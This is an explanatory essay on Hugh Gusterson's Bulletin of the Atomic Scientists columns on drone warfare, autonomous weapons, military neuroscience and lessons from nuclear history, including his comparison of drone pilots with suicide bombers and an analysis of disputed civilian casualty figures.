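# Hugh Gusterson's Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists columns on drones, autonomous weapons and other new military technology

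## Who is Hugh Gusterson, and what did he write for the Bulletin about new weapons?

Hugh Gusterson is an English anthropologist who studies the people who make and use weapons. He has taught at the University of British Columbia since 2020, and for years he wrote a regular column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other dangers from science. The Guggenheim Foundation's profile, *Hugh Gusterson*, puts the number of columns at over sixty. Four are known to deal with new military technology, one about neuroscience and three about drones. Artificial intelligence comes up only once, when Gusterson considers a drone that would find and kill its targets by itself.

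### From the weapons laboratory to the drone

Gusterson studied history at Cambridge and finished a doctorate in anthropology at Stanford in 1991. He told Alec Ash, in *The best books on Drone Warfare*, that a career spent on militarism and nuclear weapons is somewhat unusual for an anthropologist. He used the discipline's ordinary method of living with the people he studied, who worked at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. In an interview that Guernica published, he told the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that he lived in three different houses over two years, each shared with laboratory staff. He went to church every Sunday, trying several churches, and joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams.

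Gusterson told Drew Zackary in an interview for the American Ethnological Society that, while he was a graduate student doing fieldwork, one of the weapons designers he was studying stopped speaking to him because he had written a comparison of nuclear tests to rituals. The designer thought of the tests as pristine experiments. Gusterson's book from that fieldwork, *Nuclear Rites* (1996), is about how scientists and engineers come to feel that weapons work is their vocation. The estranged daughter of a weapons scientist wrote to him that she had wept over the book and then driven for several hours to try to make peace with her father.

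Gusterson taught at MIT from 1992 to 2006, then at George Mason University and George Washington University. According to UBC's profile, *Hugh Gusterson*, he also worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology and now holds a joint post in anthropology and public policy. His second book on the nuclear world, the essay collection *People of the Bomb*, came out in 2004.

By then the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Gusterson had begun writing about counterinsurgency, the attempt to defeat rebels who live among a civilian population. The subject involved his own profession, because the Pentagon had started recruiting anthropologists. In a June 2008 column, *The U.S. military's quest to weaponize culture*, he described the Pentagon's plan for 26 "Human Terrain Teams", one for each combat brigade in the two wars. Each five-person team would include an anthropologist or other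 social scientist, who would wear a military uniform and receive weapons training. This worried Gusterson, and he helped found the Network of Concerned Anthropologists, which opposed such work.

Gusterson noticed drones while he was following these wars. He told Zackary that he was interested in the attempt to automate counterinsurgency and in how drones did not fit familiar categories. The Obama administration sometimes described them as tools of police work and sometimes as weapons of war. The military could not settle whether the people who flew them were "pilots" or "operators", and when Gusterson asked whether these people had been in combat, he got very different answers.

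### A column in the Bulletin

The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945, a few months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Both had worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and they wanted the public to understand what the bomb meant and to press for control over it. The magazine is best known for its Doomsday Clock, which uses the time left until midnight to show how close its keepers judge the world to be to catastrophe. The clock first appeared on the cover in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight.

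The Bulletin was an unusual platform for an anthropologist of weapons scientists, because the people Gusterson had studied might well read him, and some did. He once argued there that conservatives and Washington bureaucrats had done more harm to the two weapons laboratories than antinuclear activists had, by exaggerating every scandal and then imposing remedies such as polygraph tests for the scientists. The article spread widely, and Gusterson told Zackary that three former laboratory directors had sent their thanks.

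The column also allowed him to write about non-nuclear subjects. In the acknowledgments to *Drone* (2016), his short book on remote-control warfare, he thanks five successive editors for "the latitude to experiment outside the normal territory of the *Bulletin*". He could take sides in the column, too. He told Zackary that as an ethnographer he tries to account for every party's version of reality and has no interest in polemical ethnography. He is much less restrained in the columns, and at one point likens an American drone strike to the work of the mafia.

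Gusterson's columns are best read as informed opinion. For *Drone* he drew on accounts by operators, victims, activists, lawyers and journalists, but he had not spent two years living among drone crews, as he had among people who worked on nuclear weapons.

### The columns on new weapons

- **Probably 2007.** In *The militarization of neuroscience*, Gusterson describes brain research with Pentagon funding and asks whether anyone can control its military use.
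- **20 January 2010.** In *An American suicide bomber?*, he compares the drone pilot, whom the enemy cannot kill, with the suicide bomber, who means to die.
- **13 October 2011.** Gusterson (2011) objects to the drone strike that killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen living in Yemen.
- **November 2013.** In *Which drone future will Americans choose?*, he sets the choices ahead on drones beside those that the United States made about nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

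Two of these dates are inferences. A blog reposted part of the neuroscience column in October 2012, but the column probably dates from around 2007, because Gusterson describes Jonathan Moreno's 2006 book *Mind Wars* as new. The 2013 column mentions a drone summit held by the antiwar group Code Pink, which Marjorie Van Cleef dates to 16 and 17 November in *Drones Around the Globe*. Lasrick, a user of the technology site Slashdot, had linked to the column by 22 November, so it must have appeared between the summit and that post.

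Four of Gusterson's more than sixty Bulletin columns are about new weapons. His 2008 column on anthropologists in uniform could count as a fifth, though it is about the military use of a social science rather than a weapon. The list may be incomplete. None of the columns on it is about AI as such, and no others by him in the Bulletin turned up on AI, robots or algorithms, or on new weapons from 2024 to 2026.

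He has also worked on related subjects outside the *Bulletin*. The Carter School's profile, *Hugh Gusterson*, lists "the social life of algorithms" among his topics, and he co-edited the book *Life by Algorithms* (2020). UBC also lists a short article in the journal *Anthropology Today*, "It's All Lavender in Gaza". Lavender is an AI system that the Israeli military has used to mark people as suspected militants. All of this came years after the drone columns and doesn't show what he thought about AI when he wrote them.

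Of the four columns, the one on Awlaki has the least to do with machinery. It is about targeted killing, a state's planned killing of a chosen person, often far from any recognised battlefield. Awlaki was a Muslim cleric who had once lived in Virginia and who preached against the United States from Yemen, where a drone killed him on 30 September 2011. Gusterson begins with the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take a person's life without due process of law. Yet the Obama administration had acted on a secret review within the executive branch and a 50-page legal memorandum that it refused to publish. He then discusses Samir Khan, a second American citizen, who died in the same car. An unnamed official claimed that the CIA had not known Khan was there. Gusterson doubts this because officials usually stress how closely they watch a target before they fire.

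Gusterson's most serious charge is that the government killed Awlaki for what he said. Obama had described Awlaki as the leader of external operations for Al Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, and unnamed officials connected him with the attempt to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. In response, Gusterson could point only to the secrecy of the evidence and a Reuters report in which officials admitted that some of it was patchy. This justifies suspicion, but it does not show that Awlaki's sermons were the reason for the strike. Gusterson's complaint about due process is stronger, because it does not depend on what Awlaki had done.

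Gusterson closes the column by arguing that the United States cannot kill its way to victory, because new leaders replace the dead ones and strikes bring in recruits. In an addendum, he reports that another drone had since killed Awlaki's 16-year-old son, also an American citizen, and that newspapers had given the death little attention.

### From the columns to the book

*Drone* came about partly by accident. MIT Press had asked Gusterson's wife, Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for a short book on nuclear reactors. As Zackary heard the story, she was too busy and told the editor to try her husband, who kept reading articles about drones. Gusterson had also written a chapter on the anthropology of drones at the invitation of the scholars Matthew Evangelista and Henry Shue, and he first planned the book as an expansion of it. He wrote the book during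 a year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

Gusterson writes in the book's acknowledgments that he tried out early versions of some of its arguments in his Bulletin column. He does not name the columns, but some of the arguments are easy to trace. In 2010 he wrote that the drone pilot "has turned combat into hunting". In a passage of the book that the Institute published separately as *The Appeal of Drones*, he describes a kind of war in which only the other side has casualties as "more like hunting than war". He returns to the strategic argument of the Awlaki column in the book's conclusion, where he observes that a kill list may grow faster than anyone can kill the people on it. He also returns to the legal worry, in a chapter on why neither the laws of war nor the Constitution's checks and balances can easily restrain drone strikes.

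The book has a different tone. Gusterson says at the start that he does not intend to make a case for or against drones, and he wanted soldiers who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan to be able to read it without throwing it aside. He is firmest on the law, and considers American drone strikes outside recognised war zones illegal. But he does not want to abolish the aircraft. He told Zackary that when an audience member asked whether the world should ban drones, he answered that if he were on the ground he would sometimes rather have a drone overhead than an F-16.

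Three years earlier, in the 2013 column, he had called an international ban on autonomous weapons an interesting idea. The two positions are consistent, since an armed drone need not be autonomous.

### Drones and autonomous weapons

A drone is an aircraft without a pilot on board, and in Gusterson's columns it is usually armed and remotely controlled. The word, which also means a male bee, seems to go back to the 1930s, when the Royal Air Force built a radio-controlled biplane called the Queen Bee for target practice. For a long time most drones were unarmed, although according to *Drone*, Iran fired rocket-propelled grenades from primitive ones during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. The American Predator began in 1995 as a reconnaissance aircraft over Bosnia. The United States did not show until February 2001 that a Predator could launch a heavier weapon, a Hellfire missile, without damaging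 its own light frame.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. If a weapon instead has a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack.

One strike that Gusterson recounts shows how drones differ from autonomous weapons, because people chose the target, watched him and decided to fire. In August 2009 a Predator drone circled about two miles above a house in Pakistan where Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, lay on the roof. Its infrared camera sent live video to CIA headquarters in Virginia, where officials watched him receive an intravenous drip. The agency then launched two Hellfire missiles by remote control, killing Mehsud and eleven other people, including his wife and her parents.

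Suppose that the same aircraft carries software with a description of the people it is to attack. It searches the area, matches a figure on a roof to the description and releases the missile, without anyone in Virginia having to look at the picture. It would then be an autonomous weapon, even with an identical airframe, camera and missile. In 2013 Gusterson was describing this second kind of drone, one able to identify and destroy targets "without any humans in the loop". He presented it as a goal engineers were still working towards, and noted that the US military had been sponsoring the research. A later Bulletin article by another writer, *From nuclear bombs to killer robots*, makes the same distinction and treats attack drones as human-controlled weapons.

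A drone that flies itself is an autonomous weapon only if it also selects its targets. In the 1960s the United States sent a jet-powered drone, the Lightning Bug, along preprogrammed routes over North Vietnam, but it was used to take photographs and fired missiles only in tests. A weapon can also have a human in the loop without much deliberation, since an officer who approves a computer's suggestion after a few seconds' glance satisfies the definition but may have decided very little. The drone strikes that Gusterson wrote about in 2010 and 2011 raised a different difficulty, because a human did decide to kill, from a place where nobody could shoot back.

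## Why did he compare drone pilots with suicide bombers?

Gusterson compared drone pilots with suicide bombers because neither gives the enemy a chance to kill in return. A suicide bomber is dead before anyone can respond, and a drone pilot is thousands of miles away. He made the comparison in his January 2010 column, *An American suicide bomber?*, to unsettle readers who found suicide bombing monstrous but saw nothing strange in how their own country killed.

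### A reply to Richard Cohen

Richard Cohen, a columnist at the Washington Post, wrote that the Taliban spend life freely and that "there is really no such thing as an American suicide bomber". He wondered whether Americans had come to cherish life too much. Gusterson answers with a story about his graduate adviser, the anthropologist Renato Rosaldo. During the Vietnam War, Rosaldo was eligible for the draft while living among the Ilongot, a headhunting people in the Philippines. He expected them to think him a coward for not wanting to fight, but they offered to hide him. They could not understand how an officer could order his own men, his "brothers", into the line of fire.

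If headhunters can find ordinary military command immoral, Cohen's disgust does not show which way of killing is worse. Gusterson also quotes the British psychoanalyst Jacqueline Rose, who could not see why dying with one's victim should be a greater sin than saving oneself.

Gusterson writes that many people in the Middle East feel about drone attacks as Cohen feels about suicide bombers. They think the attacks are cowardly, because the pilot sits in an air-conditioned pod in Nevada where his targets cannot reach him. Gusterson places the drone in a line of colonial weapons that ensure most of the dead are on one side, going back at least to the machine guns with which British and French soldiers mowed down Africans armed with spears.

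The comparison rests on an ideal of combat as a contest of reciprocal risk, in which each warrior tries to kill the other and accepts that he may be killed. Gusterson takes this idea partly from the anthropologist Talal Asad, who observed in *On Suicide Bombing* that American troops can now go to war expecting to kill but not to die. Gusterson notes that this describes drone operators much better than it describes infantry on patrol in Afghanistan.

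The drone pilot departs from the ideal by keeping his body out of the fight, and the suicide bomber departs from it in the opposite direction by destroying his own. Gusterson does not claim they are alike in other ways, and says that suicide bombing takes far more courage, or desperation. He also borrows Asad's observation that a state will stop a condemned prisoner from committing suicide so that it can execute him, which suggests that it matters who does the killing.

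### American suicide missions

Gusterson then argues that Cohen was wrong about the facts. For decades, crews in American missile silos trained to launch their weapons, expecting to die almost immediately after a launch. Gusterson had also interviewed a former special-forces officer who had trained to carry a small nuclear weapon into enemy territory on foot and leave it beside an important target. The weapon had a timer, but the officer expected to die at ground zero.

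He then extends the claim to the United States as a whole, which he says spent the Cold War rehearsing an attack that would kill millions of enemies and Americans along with them. He ends by quoting a Taliban song that the journalist David Rohde had reported: "The Americans have the atomic bomb; we have suicide bombers."

The officer with the bomb on his back is the best of these examples. The silo crews fit badly even by Gusterson's own definition, because they expected to die in a nuclear exchange, in which the enemy would have had its chance to kill in return. Their attack also didn't require their deaths, as a suicide bomber's does, and the United States rehearsed the launch partly in the hope of never having to carry it out. Still, the examples are enough to answer Cohen, because they show that Americans have asked loyal soldiers to accept near-certain death. They do not show that a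 drone pilot does anything wrong. Gusterson returned to the atomic bomb in 2013 and used its history as a guide to policy on drones.

### Must a killer be in danger?

Just war theory is the body of ethical thought on when war is justified and whom and what soldiers may attack. Gusterson concedes that it offers little guidance on either the drone operator or the suicide bomber. Its main criteria are whether the cause is just, whether the weapon is legitimate and whether the attacker has aimed at soldiers or civilians, not how near the attacker stands or whether he survives. Gusterson writes that just war theorists would presumably condemn a woman who blew herself up on a bus in Jerusalem but not the bomber who had recently killed seven people at a CIA base in Afghanistan.

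This large concession means that the comparison explains well why people think drones are cowardly, but does not prove that a drone strike is wrong. If a strike would be just with a pilot overhead, it is hard to see why it would be unjust with the pilot in Nevada.

The charge of cowardice is also much older than drones. In *Drone*, Gusterson recalls that a church council under Pope Innocent II condemned the crossbow in 1139 because it let a man strike from a distance without risk to himself. Later critics said similar things about guns and submarines. That history suggests the feeling that a weapon is cowardly may fade as the weapon becomes familiar. But people on the side using the weapon can share that feeling. In February 2013 the Pentagon announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone crews and others who affected combat without physical risk, and ranked it above the Bronze Star. Many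 veterans were outraged, and a new defence secretary cancelled the medal two months later.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser made the opposing case in "Moral Predators", published in 2010, the same year as the column. He starts from the principle that a commander who orders someone to do something worthwhile should not expose that person to lethal danger, unless the danger helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer methods cannot. Armies already send robots to defuse bombs for this reason. He concludes that the state has a duty to use a drone if it can carry out a just mission as well as a manned aircraft can, because sending a pilot would risk a life for nothing.

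Strawser's argument applies only if the mission is just and the drone spares the innocent at least as well as the alternative would. If both conditions hold, his argument is stronger than the appeal to honour, by which a pilot should risk death to make the fight look fair. General Charles Dunlap made the same point more bluntly in a remark Gusterson quotes: "I don't feel better if a lot of Americans die in the effort."

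In the book Gusterson draws on Elaine Scarry's *The Body in Pain* for a deeper reason why reciprocity might matter. Scarry describes war as a contest in which each side tries to out-injure the other. She argues that when only one side can inflict pain, the activity is torture. Gusterson suggests that "drone warfare" is, by that standard, a contradiction in terms.

But a torturer's victim is a helpless captive, whereas a Taliban commander in Pakistan could send fighters over the border to attack American troops. The two sides could hurt each other even if the commander could not hurt the pilot. Gusterson distinguishes between "mixed" and "pure" drone warfare. In mixed drone warfare, as in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones support soldiers on the ground, and by April 2014 more than 6,800 American troops had died in those two wars. In pure drone warfare, as in Pakistan and Yemen, drones work alone,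 and he counts no American troops killed. The complaint about one-sided killing is much stronger against pure drone warfare.

Even there, other people can face the danger instead. Gusterson writes that the bomber at the CIA base and the man who tried to set off a car bomb in Times Square both said drone strikes had angered them. When he once asked undergraduates whether a Taliban fighter would be entitled to travel to America and attack a drone operator on the way home from work, most said yes.

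### Precision and the figure of 700 civilians

Defenders of drones also argue that they spare civilians. A drone can circle for hours while commanders and lawyers study the picture, whereas the pilot of a fast jet may have to decide before the fuel runs low. Gusterson reports that Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch surprised some of his audience at a 2011 conference by defending drones on these grounds. Unlike the pilot's safety, sparing civilians bears directly on just war theory, which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

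Gusterson had doubted such claims before he wrote the suicide bomber column. He reviewed the analyst P. W. Singer's *Wired for War*, a book on military robots, in American Scientist (2009). Singer had praised the drone's ability to watch the back of a house for a "bad guy" escaping as troops went in at the front. Gusterson asked how an operator thousands of miles away could know that the person fleeing was not an innocent terrified of the soldiers. He then cited a talk on 20 May 2009 in which David Kilcullen, an adviser to General David Petraeus, estimated that American drones had killed 14 Taliban and 700 civilians in Pakistan.

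The figure seems to come from a Pakistani newspaper report. Citing Pakistani authorities, Mir (2009) wrote in *Drone Attacks* on 10 April that 60 strikes since January 2006 had killed 701 people, of whom 14 were wanted al-Qaeda leaders and 687 were "innocent Pakistani civilians". Two days later Cole (2009), in *Pakistan*, quoted the same numbers to American readers. In mid-May Kilcullen and Andrew Exum, a former army officer, wrote in the New York Times that drones had killed some 700 civilians, or 50 for every militant.

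Gusterson's review gives the figure with Taliban leaders in place of the original al-Qaeda leaders. The original count also has a more serious problem. It subtracts the 14 wanted leaders from the 701 dead and treats the remaining 687 as civilians, including any ordinary fighter who died beside a leader. The White House later made the reverse mistake. According to Gusterson, it counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths.

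Other counts give a very different picture:

| Count | Place and period | People killed | Civilians | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani authorities, in Mir | Pakistan, January 2006 to April 2009 | 701 | 687 | 98% |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* | Outside Iraq and Afghanistan, under George W. Bush | 416 | 167 | 40% |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in Gusterson | Pakistan, 2004 to about 2015 | 2,438–3,942 | 416–959 | 10–40% |
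| New America Foundation, in Gusterson | Pakistan, 2004 to about 2015 | 2,227–3,612 | 258–307 | 7–14% |
| Long War Journal, in Gusterson | Pakistan, 2004 to about 2015 | 2,903 | 156 | 5% |

The counts cover different periods, and their compilers trusted different sources. The Long War Journal relied heavily on unnamed American intelligence officials, while the Bureau gave more weight to Pakistani journalists and human rights activists. But none of the independent counts comes close to 98%.

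The small number of leaders is more believable. Reuters found in 2010 that, of about 500 people the CIA believed it had killed in two years, only 14 were top-tier militants, as Gusterson notes in the book. Most of the others were low-level fighters. The journalist Peter Bergen told the Senate in 2013 that about a third of the strikes in Pakistan under Bush had killed a militant leader, compared with less than 13% under Obama.

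Gusterson credited the estimate to Kilcullen but repeated it without checking how anyone had separated civilians from fighters. His doubt about precision was better founded than the number he used to support it. In *Drone*, Gusterson relies on the later counts and argues that a drone's accuracy depends on the rules its operators follow. In 2008 President Bush approved "signature strikes", which allowed the CIA to attack unidentified men because they behaved like insurgents. Under such rules, a missile can hit exactly where the crew aimed it and still kill the wrong people.

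### Closeness and moral hazard

The 2010 column presents the pilot only as a safe man in a pod, but the book describes more of what he sees. Gusterson calls the crews' experience "remote intimacy", because they may watch someone for days before they kill him and must then stay to count the dead. Brandon Bryant, a former drone operator, described watching a man lose a leg and bleed until his body, cooling on the infrared screen, became the same colour as the ground. Matt Martin, a drone pilot, felt that a man with a mortar "had it coming", but he remained troubled by the death of an old man who walked into the picture seconds before the missile struck. Martin killed both from the same distance. Gusterson concludes that an operator's beliefs about the victim can matter more than the distance between them.

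Watching people closely can also mislead a drone crew. In February 2010 a crew followed a group of Afghan travellers for four and a half hours and took their praying as a sign that they were insurgents. The attack that followed killed 23 civilians according to villagers, and 15 or 16 according to the United States. Gusterson uses the case to show how people watching blurred images fill the gaps with a story. Letting a drone pick its own targets would remove this human interpretation but might not prevent the error.

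Gusterson relies heavily on a few operators who have spoken publicly, and their experience may not be typical. In *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Jevglevskaja and Galliott found only three book-length accounts by people who had worked with these aircraft, and warned against generalising from so few. They also report that the Air Force officer Joseph Campo interviewed 111 crew members, none of whom thought the work was comparable to a video game. This supports Gusterson's view that killing on a screen is not necessarily easy. But the risk is still not reciprocal, because a pilot who has nightmares remains out of the enemy's reach.

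The book's strongest argument about safety is that drones could make war too easy for politicians to start. This is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. Gusterson traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who thought that citizens would hesitate to vote for a war whose burdens would fall on them, while a monarch could declare one without giving up any of the pleasures of his table. Drones put voters in the monarch's position. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it did not need Congress's approval to continue its air campaign in Libya, partly because no American ground troops were involved. Gusterson told Zackary that antiwar movements usually form when Americans come home in body bags, which drones are meant to prevent.

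Singer made this argument about military robots before Gusterson did. In his review for American Scientist, Gusterson had already described Singer's fear that robots "may seduce us into more wars" by seeming to reduce casualties. Alan Dowd, a supporter of strong defence, reached a similar view in Providence (2016). He holds that drones break no rule of just war theory in themselves. But the theory requires war to be a last resort, and he thinks riskless weapons are turning it into a first resort. On this view, the pilot's safety matters to just war theory because it affects the decision to fight.

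It is hard to show how large this effect is. Dowd says that Obama used drones in places where he arguably would not have sent manned aircraft, but nobody can know what he would have done without drones. Gusterson himself points out that voters sometimes want war, as the British did when Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982. The argument also conflicts with Strawser's. If danger to pilots restrains a president, keeping that restraint means risking pilots' lives, and Congress could restrain the president without that risk.

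Gusterson's proposals do not require pilots to be in danger. He would confine armed drones to recognised war zones, and he writes that a weapon's effects matter, "not the location of its operator". His 2010 comparison had rested entirely on the operator's location.

### How readers received the book

*Drone* is even-handed in tone, but it keeps the suicide bomber comparison. Gusterson calls it a "perverse parallelism" and says it partly explains why victims of both kinds of attack describe them as terrorism.

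Kurt Jacobsen, who reviewed the book for Logos, accepted the parallel and thought the difference between a missile and a suicide bomber meant little to the people in the blast. He praised the book as careful and concise, but read it as a much fiercer indictment than Gusterson says he intended. He also wrote that Gusterson found the highest casualty estimates the most credible. The book concludes more cautiously that drones had killed considerably more civilians than American leaders admitted. Jacobsen doubted that one-sided war could last, because the people under attack eventually find ways to hit back.

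By Gusterson's account, some military readers also liked the book. He told Zackary that a group of veterans in New York had invited him to give a reading, and that two or three drone operators had approached him and seemed to react positively.

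## What did he think the history of the atomic bomb teaches about new weapons?

Gusterson thought the history of the atomic bomb shows that countries should limit a weapon early, before its developers are committed to it and rivals have copied it. He compared newer technology to the bomb in two columns about six years apart. The earlier one, on brain research, is mainly about scientists, while the 2013 column on drones is about a choice facing the American government.

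### The scientists who objected in 1945

In *The militarization of neuroscience*, Gusterson blames secrecy for the lack of debate before Hiroshima. Congress did not know what it was paying for, and Harry Truman learned of the Manhattan Project only when Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. A few scientists on the project tried to start a debate. Some organised a discussion of what the bomb would mean for civilisation, although J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on its design, objected. Others wrote the Franck Report, which advised against bombing cities without a demonstration first. Gusterson writes that neither effort had any discernible effect.

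*Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) gives a fuller account of the report. James Franck, a refugee from Germany who had worked on its poison gas programme in the First World War, organised the study at the University of Chicago in May 1945. Eugene Rabinowitch, the *Bulletin*'s co-founder, did most of the writing. The authors wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the new United Nations. They predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race with the Soviet Union inevitable.

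The report went to a committee under Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, which asked four senior physicists whether a demonstration could end the war. The four, who included Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Gusterson's account of a bureaucracy on autopilot leaves out these eminent scientists, who advised it to go ahead. Still, as von Hippel points out, the committee did not ask them what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack, which was the danger the report had stressed.

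### A second chance with neuroscience

Gusterson thought neuroscience was following physics into military work, but he writes that "this time we have a chance to do better." His evidence for the trend comes from *Mind Wars*, by the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, who had noticed that security agencies were paying for some of the most exciting experiments on the brain. Moreno wrote for the Center for American Progress that, to his amazement, nobody else seemed to be asking systematically what the agencies wanted from the experiments.

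Gusterson lists seven areas in which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had funded work:

- connections between brain and machine that would let soldiers control weapons by thought;
- "living robots", meaning animals or even soldiers steered through brain implants, a method researchers had already tried on rats;
- helmets that report a soldier's mental state to someone elsewhere;
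- brain scans for interrogation or airport screening;
- pulse weapons that disrupt an enemy's thinking;
- biological agents that trigger the release of neurotoxins;
- drugs that would keep soldiers awake for days, erase traumatic memories, suppress fear or weaken inhibitions against killing.

He also points to gaps in the law. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention forbids countries to stockpile biological agents for attack but allows "defensive" research into how they work. An involuntary brain scan might violate the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination.

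Some of these technologies were much closer to working than others. Tennison and Moreno (2012), in *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, report that people with implanted electrodes had controlled a computer cursor for 1,000 days. They are more doubtful about lie detection by brain scan, which many scientists dispute. They describe "brain fingerprinting" as a test of the brain's electrical activity, whereas Gusterson listed it as a use of MRI.

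Gusterson's examples from 1945 suggest that he wanted neuroscientists to debate the military uses of their work openly and before a secret programme had built up momentum. He would have preferred that nobody do military neuroscience at all. Tennison and Moreno quote him as saying that most rational people would think "we'll all be better off" without it, but that some people in the Pentagon find it "too delicious to ignore".

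They reply that such a world is unlikely, because the same research serves both patients and armies. They also say that if universities cut their ties with the military, the work may continue in secret, where the public cannot question it. This fits Gusterson's own complaint about the Manhattan Project. It is a good objection to a general boycott, but a weaker one to refusing particular projects. *Neuroscience and war* (Choccy, 2010) reports that a pledge not to cooperate with aggressive military uses was circulating among neuroscientists in 2010.

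But neuroscientists were divided, as the physicists had been. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists don't believe in souls* says that two leading neuroscientists, Floyd Bloom and Michael Gazzaniga, helped write a case for military brain research. Moreno was not a pacifist, and TRANSCEND Media Service's *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?* reports that he considered some neuroweapons more humane than bombs or torture. No reader of these columns seems to have published a direct reply to the one on neuroscience. The closest is the exchange with Tennison and Moreno, which is about a separate remark.

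### Was neuroscience ever a civilian science?

Gusterson begins the column with the Pentagon taking an interest in a fast-moving field of science. A researcher who studies war and medicine rejects that kind of story in The Conversation, arguing that nobody can "weaponize" neuroscience because it was partly military from the start. Military money helped establish the discipline after the Second World War, at army institutes and at universities such as Harvard and MIT. The idea of studying the brain's anatomy together with psychology and psychiatry came from the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research.

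Gusterson also doubts that anyone can separate helpful uses from harmful ones. A brain-machine interface may move a veteran's artificial arm and also fly a drone. Even treating a soldier's brain injury can serve war, since a soldier who recovers can fight again.

This objection damages Gusterson's history more than his proposal. If he is wrong about the origins of neuroscience, there was no innocent science to protect, but scientists could still refuse to work on a drug that makes killing easier. The practical difficulty is that neuroscientists who objected would often be objecting to their own sponsors. DARPA had about $240 million for cognitive neuroscience in 2011, according to Tennison and Moreno. *Why You Should Care about Pentagon Funding of Obama's BRAIN Initiative*, in Scientific American, reports that DARPA was also the biggest funder of that large brain research programme when Barack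 Obama launched it, with $50 million against $40 million from the National Institutes of Health.

The bomb is also an awkward model for this kind of research. According to an article in The Scientist, physicists developed it for an explicit purpose under the pressure of national security. The Franck Report could therefore address one weapon and one decision. A neuroscientist working on memory or sleep may have no comparable moment to object.

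### The argument about drones

In his 2013 column, Gusterson writes that the United States is at "a fork in the road" over drones, as it was over nuclear weapons in the late 1940s. His argument has six steps:

1. After Hiroshima, Oppenheimer, the physicist Leo Szilard and the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal wanted international control of nuclear weapons, but opponents in the Truman administration outmanoeuvred them.
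2. The American monopoly lasted only four years.
3. The arms race that followed exposed American cities to total destruction and left behind surplus warheads and contaminated land.
4. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later regretted two missed chances to avoid it.
5. In 2013 the United States again had a lead that would not last, since only Britain and Israel had also used armed drones.
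6. It should therefore accept limits before other countries catch up.

One of Bundy's two missed chances is international control. The other is almost certainly the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, which his book *Danger and Survival* treats as the other great lost opportunity of the Truman years.

Gusterson expects opponents to say that "you can't stop technology". In a passage that Lasrick quoted on Slashdot, he treats this as an excuse politicians might use for giving free rein to inventors, security officials and companies selling drones, when they could set clear limits at home and abroad.

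Nuclear history supports him on this point. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground. A 1972 treaty and a later protocol limited each country to one missile defense site with at most 100 interceptors. But both agreements came long after 1945, so a government that misses the first opportunity may get another. Von Hippel also shows that public fear helped the scientists. Fallout from a 1954 test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and Americans in the suburbs objected when the Pentagon planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. By contrast, American drone strikes took place in countries most Americans would never visit.

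### Could anyone have controlled the bomb?

International control meant placing atomic energy under an international authority instead of leaving it to competing national programmes. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the aim was to prevent an arms race while still sharing the benefits of the new energy.

Gusterson oversimplifies when he presents the failure of international control as a defeat inside Washington. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025) recounts that in November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada jointly proposed United Nations action to eliminate atomic weapons. The following year the United States proposed an authority with a worldwide monopoly and powers of enforcement that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Correll (2015) writes that Moscow wanted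 the United States to eliminate its own weapons first.

Three of the four men on Gusterson's list, Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer, had shaped the American offer. Bundy called them its "three decisive figures" in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books, and wrote that the Soviet response had left each of them wary of proposing anything weaker. By the late 1940s several other atomic scientists had lost faith in international control, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*.

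Some of the history supports Gusterson. According to a review of *Danger and Survival* in The New York Review of Books, Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan, saw the bomb as a "winning weapon", and some of the plan's supporters hoped the Soviets would refuse. Stimson had urged Truman in September 1945 to take up the question with Moscow, but Truman passed it to the United Nations. After the Soviets refused, nobody tried a more modest bargain that would have let both countries have bombs but limited their number and use.

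Joseph Stalin began a nuclear weapons programme in 1943, using intelligence about the American and British work, so no policy adopted after Hiroshima could have stopped him from starting one. According to von Hippel, the attack on Hiroshima led Stalin to give the programme much higher priority. The physicist Niels Bohr had seen the danger in 1944 and asked Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to consider talking to Stalin about the bomb. Roosevelt showed interest, but Churchill refused.

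The United States therefore probably could not have prevented a Soviet bomb by accepting international control. Gusterson writes as if the failure in Washington caused the Soviet test of 1949, but the dates do not support that. His argument would have been stronger if he had relied on the untried bargain over numbers and use. That bargain is also closer to anything governments might agree about drones, which many countries were bound to have.

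### The hydrogen bomb and the missing proposal

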